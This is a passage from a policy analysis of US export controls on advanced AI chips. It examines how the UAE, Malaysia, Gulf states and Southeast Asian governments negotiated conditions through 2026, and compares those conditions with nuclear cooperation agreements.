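American technology companies had opposed the caps from the start. Before the rule came out, industry groups complained privately to officials that it would hit "mainstream, everyday" uses of AI and more than a quarter of the world's demand for data centres, according to Eitel. Some members of Congress also wanted to get rid of the rule. By May, the Carnegie Endowment wrote, companies eager to open foreign markets were pressing the new administration, and the software company Oracle wanted it to "flood the zone" with American products. According to the law firm Steptoe (2025), critics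 also feared that the caps would push undecided countries towards China.

The rule was easy to repeal after the change of president because its main duties had not yet begun when Joe Biden left office, so his successor could drop it without undoing any existing arrangements. Biden's officials had also skipped the usual consultation by declaring that the rule was not a "significant regulatory action". Eitel had suggested in January that Trump's officials might find the rule too onerous and repeal it.

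When BIS announced its decision, it said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. Officials therefore found the allies' complaint at least useful.

But the remedy BIS chose fits the companies' demands better. Chavez and Eitel wanted four countries promoted, which BIS could have done with a short amendment while keeping the caps for everyone else. Instead, it dropped the caps for every country, including many that had made no public complaint. Allies, companies and the new president all pushed in the same direction during the same four months, so nobody can measure how much each contributed, and the allies and companies never faced an administration determined to keep the rule.

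The episode is also weak evidence about governments that have already accepted conditions. Poland had not yet signed anything under the rule or received chips under its terms, so it risked little by complaining.

Not every country benefited for long. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security said only that it would not enforce the rule, and left it in the regulations until November 2026. The measure that rescinded the rule also imposed licence requirements on sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which the caps would have covered, ending their reprieve after 18 months. The Gulf states gained even less, because a 2023 rule still required a licence for every large sale to them.

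### The UAE's concessions before 2026

The UAE started from a weaker position than Poland. It has no defence treaty with the United States, American intelligence agencies had warned about its relationship with China, and its leading AI company, G42, had used Chinese equipment. Because G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser, a promise from the company was close to a promise from the state.

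G42 made its first large concessions, removing Huawei equipment and selling its Chinese holdings, before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024. Steptoe describes reduced partnerships with Chinese firms as a condition of chip deals the Biden administration negotiated. According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials also tried and failed to reach a broader agreement with the Emirati government. The Emiratis had given up Chinese suppliers for American ones, but those suppliers still needed Washington's approval for their sales, one application at a time.

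The May 2025 deal, reportedly for up to 500,000 chips a year, was far larger, but many of its terms were unsettled or secret. Just Security noted soon afterwards that it was unclear what security information Washington would receive, who could use the data centres remotely and what the penalties for violations would be. It added that officials who disliked the deal might delay licences, add conditions or try to reopen the terms.

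The licences came slowly. The Commerce Department gave the first approvals in November 2025, six months after the deal, allowing G42 and Humain, the Saudi state-owned AI company, to buy up to 35,000 chips each. That was enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year and Humain had announced plans for 600,000 over three years, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). By July 2026, G42 had received only a first batch of unknown size.

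Security concerns explain part of the delay. The State Department hinted at doubts about sending sensitive technology to the UAE, perhaps because of G42's reported ties to Huawei, and members of Congress worried about China. But the Commerce Department reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. When it announced the approvals, it mentioned security and reporting requirements but not this demand.

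If the report is right, this is a clearer case of linkage than anything in Washington's dealings with Britain or the EU, because officials were holding back chips while they pressed for investment. The demand may not have been new, though, since the UAE had made its investment pledges in the same agreement that promised the chips. American officials could therefore say that they were holding it to a bargain. A government that accepts an investment clause in a chip agreement lets Washington make the same argument later.

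### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026, BIS removed the UAE from its groups of countries of concern for missile technology and for chemical and biological weapons, and moved it into A:5, the group that contains America's close allies in Europe and Asia. Just Security called the outcome "a remarkable victory" for the UAE and concluded that G42 could now buy millions of AI chips without the security conditions placed on earlier shipments.

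The rule is narrower than that. Leaving the missile-technology group would normally have ended the licence requirement for AI chips across the whole country. In the text of the rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted three sets of buyers:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies
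- G42 and Core42, its cloud computing business
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI

Any other company in the UAE still needs a licence, which a company in Germany or Japan does not. G42 and Core42 are exempt only for chips, while the American companies on the list can also buy some military and other sensitive goods without a licence.

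Lawyers noticed the limits at once. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses that only approved buyers get the chips freely. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrects press coverage that described chips, satellites and military goods as licence-free for the UAE in general. Combs' *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, also disputed some of the commentary and said the change would improve security. Core42 was one of the change's main beneficiaries.

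The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027, about nine months after it began, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If the two companies have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep their status. The rule does not define the term, but Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. Five days after the rule took effect, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors.

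This may be the most Washington has asked of the UAE. In 2024, G42 changed its suppliers and sold some investments, but now its owners would sell most of the company. They would get a good price if investors value G42 highly, and they might keep much of their influence. Still, the American government would have more direct authority over the UAE's main AI company than an export licence gives it.

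The expiry date also affects bargaining, because officials usually have to act to take an approval away, whereas this one lapses if they do nothing. Suppose the UAE and the United States have a dispute over oil production and, as in the earlier example, the UAE would lose 20 units from a chip cut-off and the United States would lose 5. In autumn 2026, both governments might put the chance of a cut-off at one in ten, which would give the UAE 49.25 of the 100 units at stake. In March 2027, with the exemption about to lapse, they might put it at one in two, and the UAE would get 46.25. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the exemptions for the Emirati government and the American companies have no end date.

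The rule also makes it harder for the US to apply pressure by delaying new applications. When a company in the UAE asks to join the approved list, the Commerce Secretary has to decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which help to review ordinary licences, have no stated role in the decision. That makes approval faster, but it also leaves fewer officials who could object if someone tied approval to a trade dispute.

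### Conditions that remained or came back

The investment demand was the hardest of the UAE's obligations to defend as a security measure, but it outlasted the security terms in G42's licences. In its press release *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its own AI spending with investment in American AI infrastructure.

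Just Security raised particular concerns about remote access. The United States had used export licences to limit Chinese companies' use of data centres in the UAE, and those limits lapsed for buyers who no longer needed a licence. Four months later, BIS restored some of this control in its worldwide rule on remote access. The UAE cannot bargain this limit away as easily because it is now part of a general policy instead of a negotiated term.

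In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also warned that it might downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion. An American official could therefore reverse what the UAE gained in July. Because the UAE is a busy trading hub, it could plausibly be accused of lax enforcement.

### Why the UAE got better terms

American officials emphasized the war with Iran in explaining the exemption. They said the UAE had joined in military strikes, intercepted Iranian missiles and drones, and helped keep shipping safe in the Strait of Hormuz, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *U.S. Relaxes AI Chip Curbs for UAE Following Support in Iran Conflict*. BIS cited the American operation in both the rule and the press release. The timing fits this explanation, since Washington approved few chips in the nine months between the May 2025 deal and the war, then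 granted the exemption about four months after the fighting began.

If the war was the main reason, the UAE benefited from issue linkage. It gave military help that Washington badly wanted and received chips, though it had been the weaker party in chip negotiations. A buyer with something valuable to offer on another issue can use linkage too, although analysts who recommend using chips as leverage usually describe the United States doing it.

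Investment is a second explanation. BIS put Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, and the Commerce Department had pressed the UAE over its pledges before the first approvals. As in the explanation based on the war, this would be an exchange across policy areas, with the UAE providing investment.

Some Democrats in Congress suspect a third reason, the UAE's financial ties to the president's family. Before the November 2025 approvals, Sheikh Tahnoon bought a half-billion-dollar stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report, describes how MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm, used the venture's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In the July rule, BIS promised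 to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX. It made no such promise to any other company and did not explain why it made this one.

Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule. Administration officials say it reflects the security partnership and the UAE's commitments against diversion. The payments and the favourable treatment are both on record, but no public document connects them. The promise to MGX is harder to explain by the war than the rest of the rule, although officials may have wanted to encourage one of the UAE's main investors in AI.

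BIS also praised the UAE's export controls, and it keeps an export-control officer in the country. A good record probably made the exemption easier to defend, but it explains the timing less well, because G42 had taken its main steps to distance itself from China more than two years earlier.

### Saudi Arabia, Israel and Qatar

Neither Saudi Arabia nor Israel got A:5 status in July. Just Security expected both to seek a similar arrangement and doubted that Washington could keep favouring the UAE over them. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that either had obtained one, and any requests since July seem to have stayed private.

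Israel had fought Iran alongside the United States, so helping in the war was evidently not enough to earn the status. But Israel also needed it less, because it belongs to the A:6 group, whose buyers are exempt from the chip licence that Gulf buyers need. Promotion would mainly ease its trade in other sensitive goods. Since July, Israel has sought more chips through commercial deals. Nvidia said at the end of November that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026).

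Saudi Arabia is a better comparison for the UAE. Both are partners without a defence treaty, both have needed licences since 2023, and Humain got the same allocation as G42 in November 2025. Saudi Arabia had also pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States, but it did not get the exemption. However, the UAE's investments were larger, officials publicly credited its part in the war, G42 had worked under American security terms for longer, and a senior Emirati had bought a stake in the Trump family's venture. Comparing only two countries cannot show which of these differences mattered.

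Humain may also have been less ready for a larger allocation. It had received at least some of its chips in December 2025, but in a podcast interview in May 2026 its executives gave few specifics about its planned data centres.

Qatar, another Gulf partner, obtained many more chips without the UAE's status. On 15 November 2026, it joined Israel, the UAE and others in signing the San Francisco Declaration, an American-led accord on protecting AI supply chains, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). The article does not name Saudi Arabia among the Middle Eastern signatories. Eight days after the signing, Washington announced it had approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, up to 200,000 of them for American-owned data centres. The timing suggests that signing helped, but officials must have been working on so large an approval well before the ceremony.

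| Country | Needs a licence for AI chips? | Known approvals or plans |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Not for its government or listed companies; others do | Up to 35,000 for G42 in November 2025; no limit stated in the July rule |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Up to 35,000 for Humain in November 2025 |
| Israel | No | More than 200,000 by 2030, in Nvidia's plan |
| Qatar | Yes | 300,000 approved in November 2026 |

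Qatar's approval was more than eight times the size of Humain's first allocation. A government that wants many chips soon may therefore do better negotiating one large approval than seeking a new export status, but it will have to negotiate again when the chips need replacing.

### How far the conditions constrained the UAE

The UAE's chip terms improved with each negotiation, up to the exemption of July 2026. They should have become worse if accepting conditions had steadily weakened the country, so the improvement supports the view that a buyer can widen its access by complying.

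But the demands on the UAE also grew. The Biden administration wanted G42 to leave its Chinese partners and guard its chips. The Trump administration also wanted investment in the United States, and then a change in G42's nationality. Each request came after the UAE had met, or promised to meet, the previous one, and the later requests had less to do with keeping chips out of China. American officials may have asked for more because the UAE was buying more, or because they had learned that it would keep agreeing. The public record fits both explanations.

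Washington seems to have gained little on China in July. Analysts had urged it in 2025 to use the chips to limit Gulf investment in Chinese technology companies and to end joint military exercises with China. Just Security found that the UAE had made no new security commitments and no visible concessions over its relationships with China or Russia. American leverage should have been considerable, because G42 had been waiting more than a year for most of its chips and the war had made building data centres in the Gulf slower and riskier. But Washington also wanted the UAE's help against Iran, so a quarrel over chips would have done more damage than usual. Just Security argues that the administration gave away valuable leverage for very little. The chips may also have been less useful as leverage during a war than they had seemed in 2025, or the UAE may have made promises about China in private.

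Few governments could follow the Emirati example. Just Security noted in 2025 that Brazil, India and Mexico lack the sovereign wealth funds and authoritarian political systems that let Gulf rulers invest in AI so quickly. The UAE also had armed forces that were useful to the United States in a war. For a government that can offer only a good compliance record, a better guide is what G42 had obtained by November 2025, before the war. G42 had given up its Chinese holdings and accepted American security terms, and the Emirati state had promised large investments. In return, G42 had permission to buy about a third of the chips it had wanted for one year.

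Even the UAE could lose what it won. Just Security wrote in July that the decision might not survive a change of leadership in Washington. The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, three months before G42's exemption is due to expire.

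## Do terms accepted by one government become terms for others?

In late February 2026 the Commerce Department circulated a draft rule that would have extended parts of its Gulf chip agreements to buyers everywhere, but withdrew it about two weeks later. This is the closest the US government has come to applying the terms one government accepted to all others. Some terms have spread to other buyers, but the US government seems to have wanted most of them before any buyer agreed to them.

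Malaysia's case offers some evidence on whether a government that accepts terms early gets better treatment later. Malaysia restricted re-exports of AI chips in 2025 and then signed a trade agreement that would align it with American export controls. In November 2026 it got the same licence requirement as Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

### From G42 to a general rule

One claim about precedent is that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 generalised the terms that Microsoft and G42 had agreed nine months earlier. The timing is consistent with this claim, and the rule and the agreement overlap in requiring a large buyer to meet security standards.

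This overlap proves little, because officials who worry about diversion would want guards and records from any large buyer. A term specific to the first deal, or one with no obvious security purpose, would be better evidence if it reappeared. G42 had sold its shares in Chinese companies, and Microsoft could take it to arbitration in London, but the rule didn't require other buyers to sell such shares or accept such arbitration. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the main lesson officials took from the G42 talks was that they could not repeat them with every country.

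### The draft rule of early 2026

The Trump administration's draft is stronger evidence, because it included a term that does nothing to stop smuggling. Alper and Nellis of Reuters saw the document in March 2026 and reported that its demands grew with the number of chips:

| Chips wanted | What the draft would have required |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | Possibly a licence, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer accepted software that stopped it linking them into a cluster |
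| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possibly visits by US export-control officials as well |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centres, or security guarantees |

Saudi Arabia had already had to give such assurances to buy advanced chips. The Commerce Department confirmed on 5 March that it was discussing new rules. It cited its "historic Middle East agreements", in which Saudi Arabia and the UAE agreed to invest in the United States, and said officials were discussing "formalizing that approach". Officials rarely say so openly that they mean to use one buyer's terms as a model for others.

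The draft would also have extended those terms from partners to treaty allies, including Britain and Japan, which the Diffusion Rule had exempted from its caps. The draft would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). A European "gigafactory" with about 100,000 chips might have needed a government's promise to Washington before its chips could ship, and a site twice that size might have needed an investment in the United States.

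Saif Khan, a national security official under President Biden, told Reuters that the rule could help against diversion to China. But he thought the worldwide licence requirement was too broad and raised concerns that the administration wanted "negotiation leverage with allies". That concern is harder to assess because buyers could offer security guarantees in place of investment, and the reported terms do not show whether the drafters meant buyers or officials to choose between them. Officials with that choice could have demanded money from any government with a large project, whereas the top tier would have been only a strict security term if buyers could always choose the guarantees.

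The department pulled the draft on 13 March, eight days after Reuters described it, and gave no official reason. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) notes that the government website that tracks new rules recorded the withdrawal without details. Freifeld quotes a US official who said the rule "was always a draft", and a former official who thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to combine AI leadership with national security. Allied governments may have complained in private, but they had very little time to organise a protest, and nobody has credited them with the withdrawal.

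The withdrawal stopped the Gulf terms from becoming a general rule, but officials could still seek the same terms in separate negotiations. That may be worse for some buyers, because with a published threshold a government would at least have known that an order of 90,000 chips did not require an investment pledge.

### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia is a US partner without a defence treaty and one of the largest data-centre markets in Southeast Asia. In early July 2025 the press reported that Washington was considering limits on AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia was also negotiating over a threatened 25 per cent US tariff.

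On 14 July Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting American AI chips from the country, or moving them through it, would need a permit under its Strategic Trade Act of 2010. Companies had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if they knew or suspected that someone would misuse the chips. The rule took effect immediately, and the ministry said it closed a gap while the ministry considered adding the chips to its permanent list of controlled goods.

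Malaysia had its own reasons to act, since a reputation for smuggling could have deterred investors, but the timing suggests it also hoped to prevent American restrictions. The permit covered chips leaving Malaysia or passing through it. It did not require importers to register their purchases or data centres to name their tenants, so it gave officials no full record of which chips were in the country or who was using them.

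### The trade agreement of October 2025

President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Under the agreement, most Malaysian goods face a 19 per cent tariff and some are exempt. Among many other commitments, Malaysia promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. Britain and the EU had refused to make a similar concession.

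Under Article 5.1, if the United States restricts imports of goods or services from a third country and considers the measure relevant to its economic or national security, it can notify Malaysia. Malaysia "shall" then adopt a measure with "equivalent restrictive effect" to address a shared security concern, or agree on a timetable for doing so.

Article 5.2 covers exports, so it bears more directly on chips. It commits Malaysia to align with unilateral American export controls and to keep its companies from undermining them, for instance by selling a customer what American firms may not. Unilateral controls are those Washington sets alone, rather than by agreement with other supplier countries. They include the BIS chip rules, which Washington can change without other countries' agreement.

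Critics in Malaysia, including the former trade minister Azmin Ali, argued that the agreement surrendered part of the country's sovereignty. They said that if the United States restricted Chinese goods, Malaysia would have to do the same, even though China is its largest trading partner. China's commerce ministry told Malaysian officials in November 2025 that it had "grave concerns" about parts of the text. The Malaysian trade ministry replied that Article 5.1 did not apply automatically. It said Malaysia would act only where it shared the American concern, and under its own laws.

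The text gives some support to both readings. The reference to a shared concern gives Malaysia grounds to refuse, but the process starts with an American judgement about American security, and the agreement names no neutral body to decide whether Malaysia shares the concern. If the two governments disagreed, the outcome would depend on which of them had less to lose from a dispute. Malaysia exports much of its electronics to the United States, so it would have reason to give way even if the ministry's legal reading were correct.

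Cambodia accepted very similar security clauses on the same day as Malaysia, probably because both governments received the same American template, so the similarity is not clear evidence of a precedent effect. Indonesia signed an agreement with comparable clauses in February 2026, and Malaysia's consent may have made it harder for Indonesia to call them unreasonable. To show that it did, researchers would need drafts of the Indonesian agreement or an account from someone in the talks.

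The agreement takes effect only after both governments have completed their domestic procedures and notified each other. It was still unratified in June 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). Five opposition MPs had gone to court over it, and the government applied to have the case thrown out (The Star, *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal*, 2026). In July the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, promised to assess the agreement and consult MPs before any decision on ratification (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026). By early December there was no public sign that the agreement had taken effect, so Malaysia has signed Articles 5.1 and 5.2 but is not yet bound by them.

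### The licence rule of November 2026

The licence requirement for the five countries is part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on remote access. The requirement covers shipments of advanced AI chips to each country and transfers within it. The bureau announced the rule on 16 November 2026, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

The immediate background was a scandal over Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. It allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region, according to *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

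The exemption for companies with American headquarters extends to their subsidiaries. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, describes the result as a two-tier market in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google keep easy access while local operators have to apply. This unequal access may matter more than the licence itself. A Malaysian operator that waits months for approval can lose customers to an American competitor, which gives it a reason to look for an American owner.

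The separate rule on Chinese customers applies to data centres everywhere, including American ones. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power of sites that work together as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a Chinese tenant across several linked buildings. Data centres that already served such tenants above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator in Johor, the Malaysian state with the fastest-growing cluster, could have to drop a large customer before it knows how strictly BIS will apply the rule.

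Better treatment for American companies is the chip term that has recurred most often, appearing in the preliminary UAE deal, the July 2026 exemption and the approval for Qatar. The idea predates the UAE deal, since the Diffusion Rule had already offered American cloud companies a worldwide authorisation. Officials of both parties seem to have preferred American operators from the start, so the UAE's consent probably showed them only that such terms were achievable.

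The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The council's involvement fits the stated security purpose. The Treasury also negotiates with other governments on economic matters, so its involvement gives buyers some reason to wonder whether trade disputes will affect their licences, but it is not evidence that such disputes have done so.

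### How the five governments responded

None of the five appears to have threatened retaliation or told its companies to ignore the rule.

| Country | Earlier dealings with Washington | First response to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Chip permit rule; unratified trade agreement | Told data centres to comply, then resisted wider limits |
| Singapore | Free trade agreement since 2004 | Sought access for trusted local companies |
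| Indonesia | Trade agreement signed in February 2026 | Reviewed the rule and consulted industry |
| Thailand | Defence ally; outline trade deal of October 2025 | Promised closer scrutiny of data centres |
| Brazil | Open tariff dispute in 2025 | Little on the public record |

Thailand was the most accommodating. Its vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the government was "prepared" for the rule and did not want the country to become a hub for passing chips to China, according to Ang. At the FBI's request, Indonesian officials had already traced chips bought by Megaspeed and raided its local subsidiary, where they found server racks without the processors.

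Two Singaporean ministries said they did not condone firms that used the country to get round other states' laws, and that they were exploring with Washington how to "facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies". Garekar reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry has also said the US Justice Department and the FBI gave little help with its own chip investigations despite repeated requests.

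Malaysia's trade minister, Johari, began by telling data centres to comply with the US rule on AI chips. He said on 18 November that the rule would give investors "clear direction", and promised to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had explained the requirements, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). But he said that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips illegally, and that it could not "simply accuse" companies without names and shipping records.

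Two weeks later Johari asked Washington for the names of the companies importing Nvidia's advanced chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Malaysian authorities lacked proper records of the customers. The request exposed the gap in the 2025 permit rule. American exporters and officials know much more than Malaysia does about who bought what, so Malaysia had to ask the government restricting it for the information it needed to show that it was a reliable buyer.

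Anwar told parliament on 1 December that he would accept that chips made in Malaysia by American companies could go only to the United States, but not any condition that stopped Chinese or other firms from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he had put this position to Trump, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer.

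The condition Anwar accepted differs from the one in the November rule, which covers AI chips entering Malaysia for use in data centres. He may have been describing a demand from the wider trade talks, or have conflated the two. Either way, he said Malaysia had "no other choice" but to accept the condition if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries.

By 6 December Anwar was calling the restrictions "quite worrying" and had asked two ministers to assess their effect on an industry with tens of thousands of workers. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) also reports that he was negotiating a common position with other members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional bloc, and working with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong.

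The four Southeast Asian governments would be sensible to adopt a common position. If they negotiate separately, Washington can present whatever the most willing of them accepts to the next as normal. Negotiating together would prevent this, provided none of them makes its own arrangement first. Singapore may find it hard to resist making one. It has a strong record of enforcement and wants access for its own companies, and a special status for them would be worth more to Singapore if its neighbours did not have it.

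### Did earlier cooperation help Malaysia?

BIS applied the same licence requirement to Malaysia, which had restricted re-exports sixteen months earlier; to a defence ally; and to Brazil, which had spent much of 2025 in a tariff dispute with Trump. If cooperation on trade or chips had much influence on the terms, the five countries would probably have received different ones.

This comparison calls for caution because, without its permit rule, Malaysia might have faced something harsher, such as a halt to shipments. The rule also may not have worked well enough to earn a reward. On 13 November 2026 the trade ministry was still checking with customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had left again and, if so, whether legally. An American official could reasonably have concluded that Malaysia meant well but did not know where the chips were.

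Tariffs are a clearer test, because Malaysia's agreement included a specific promise. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs behind the 19 per cent rate, and the administration began preparing new ones under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. By December Malaysian goods faced a 10 per cent tariff over forced labour, and the administration had proposed another over excess industrial capacity. Johari warned that the second tariff, if set at 18 per cent, would bring the total to 28 per cent (Free Malaysia Today, *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari*, 2026).

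Washington had indicated a range of 18 to 25 per cent for the second tariff, so the total could reach 35 per cent. Johari planned to negotiate until the end of March 2027 to hold it at 19 per cent, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027* (2026). He argued that Malaysia had been among the first countries to sign and that Washington should take its commitments into account, but he could not rely on having signed early to protect Malaysia from a higher tariff.

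It is harder to say whether the agreement limited what Malaysia could say about chips. If it had been in force, protesting against the new licences would have been awkward for a government that had promised to align with American export controls. Malaysia's first response was mild, but Singapore, which had signed no such agreement, was about as mild. Malaysia also later stated a firmer public limit than any of the others. Malaysia's data centres have attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, which explains both its early caution and its later alarm.

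The agreement may have constrained Malaysia less directly. Johari's best argument on tariffs is the 19 per cent ceiling, which comes from the same unratified text as Article 5. A minister who cites the ceiling as a commitment can hardly dismiss the export-control clause as an empty draft. Malaysia could abandon the whole agreement, but it would then have to argue against higher tariffs without it. No Malaysian minister has publicly given this as a reason for accepting the licence rule, so this is an inference from the government's position.

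Singapore also spoke more bluntly about tariffs than about chips. Wong called American claims of excess capacity "misguided and wrong", while his ministries said only that they were studying the chip rule. The government may have been more careful about chips because it feared for its supply, or because the United States had a stronger case on chips, since diversion through the region is a real problem that Singapore has investigated too.

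American requests to Malaysia continued after the trade agreement. In late October 2026, about three weeks before the licence rule, Rubio telephoned Anwar to say that Washington wanted American companies to take part in a 2 billion ringgit ($480 million) project meant to give Malaysia more control over its national data. Malaysia is now preparing two separate systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026), a Bloomberg report of 9 December. Anwar gave Washington a share in the project without shutting China out, which is roughly the position he had taken in parliament, though two systems will presumably cost more than one. The timing alone cannot show whether concern about chip licences influenced him.

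### Nuclear cooperation agreements

The record on chips covers less than three years, but the United States has attached conditions to nuclear exports for much longer. Under Section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act, American companies can export reactors and nuclear fuel only to countries whose governments have signed a cooperation agreement with Washington. These "123 agreements" restrict what the buyer may do with the material and usually last for decades. The most contested restrictions concern enrichment, which turns uranium into reactor fuel, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. A country that can do either is much closer to being able to make a nuclear bomb.

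In its 2009 agreement, the UAE gave up both activities on its own territory. American supporters of strict controls called this the "gold standard" and hoped other countries would follow. The UAE protected itself with an agreed minute attached to the text, which provides that the UAE's terms shall be no less favourable than those the United States gives any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. If one of those states gets a better agreement, the UAE can ask for the details and for consultations on amending its own, but its terms do not change automatically.

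A clause like this also affects the neighbour. Suppose the United States would lose 3 units by allowing Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium, and Saudi Arabia would offer something worth 5 in return. Washington would gain 2 units by agreeing. But if it then had to give the UAE the same right for nothing, it would lose another 3 and end up 1 unit worse off, so it would refuse the Saudi deal. A guarantee of equal terms therefore makes Washington negotiate harder with everyone who comes later.

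The UAE has only a right to consultations, which is weaker. If Washington thought there was a one-in-three chance that consultations would end with the UAE getting the same right, its expected additional loss would be 1 unit instead of 3. The Saudi deal would then leave Washington 1 unit better off.

The Emirati terms did not become a general standard. Taiwan accepted a binding ban on enrichment and reprocessing when it renewed its agreement in 2014, but Vietnam, which signed the same year, stated only that it intended to buy its fuel abroad. Jordan would not give up the right to enrich, and Saudi Arabia resisted doing so for years.

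In November 2025 the United States and Saudi Arabia announced that they had finished negotiating. A Trump administration report to Congress, which became public in February 2026, described extra safeguards for possible cooperation in enrichment instead of a ban. Saudi Arabia had thus persuaded the United States to leave open the possibility of enrichment, which the UAE had renounced. Once an agreement on those terms takes effect, the UAE can invoke its minute. It will have spent well over a decade under the stricter terms, though it built four reactors in that time and does not seem to have needed enrichment to run them.

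Chip buyers could ask for a similar clause. Saudi Arabia could have used one in July 2026, when BIS exempted Emirati buyers from licensing but not Saudi ones. Even a right to see the details of the exemption and demand consultations would have given Saudi officials a formal way to raise the difference in treatment.

A generous term for one ally does not always extend to another. South Korea's 1974 nuclear agreement with the United States required American consent before South Korea could reprocess US-supplied fuel. Japan, also a treaty ally, obtained general consent in advance in 1988. South Korea asked for similar treatment but did not get it, so the 1974 condition stayed in place.

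Negotiations on a new agreement began in 2010 and took so long that the two governments had to extend the old one by two years. The version that took effect in 2015 did not include the Emirati ban. It allowed some early-stage research on used fuel and set up a joint commission to consider further requests, but South Korea still needed American agreement to enrich uranium or fully reprocess used fuel.

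The next large change came in November 2025, when Washington said it supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. The statement was part of a joint document that also covered tariffs, nuclear-powered submarines and $350 billion of South Korean investment in the United States. South Korea made progress on the condition after half a century, when it had something large to offer on other subjects, much as the UAE did with chips in 2026.

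The United States had reason to be cautious, because South Korea had tried to develop nuclear weapons in the 1970s. We therefore cannot conclude from the length of the dispute that American officials kept the restriction as leverage. But because of the original agreement, South Korea was the side that had to ask for a change, and it was still asking fifty years later.

Chips differ from nuclear fuel in several ways that weaken the comparison. American consent rights apply to nuclear fuel for as long as the material exists, while an AI chip is obsolete within about five years. A condition on old chips therefore stops mattering sooner, but the buyer also has to return to Washington sooner for new ones. A 123 agreement goes before Congress and is slow to change, whereas the Commerce Department could circulate a worldwide chip rule and drop it within two weeks. Nearly every country has also joined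 a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which gives American nuclear conditions a legitimacy that rules on computing power don't get from any treaty.

Reactor buyers also have more suppliers to choose from than buyers of advanced AI chips. Months after signing its nuclear agreement with the United States, the UAE ordered its reactors from a South Korean consortium, although the US government still had a say because the design used American technology. Saudi Arabia could refuse the terms the UAE had accepted for sixteen years partly because Russia, China, France and South Korea all wanted to sell it reactors. A Malaysian data centre that needs the most advanced AI chips next year does not have that choice of suppliers.

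## Do conditions built into hardware give more leverage than licences?

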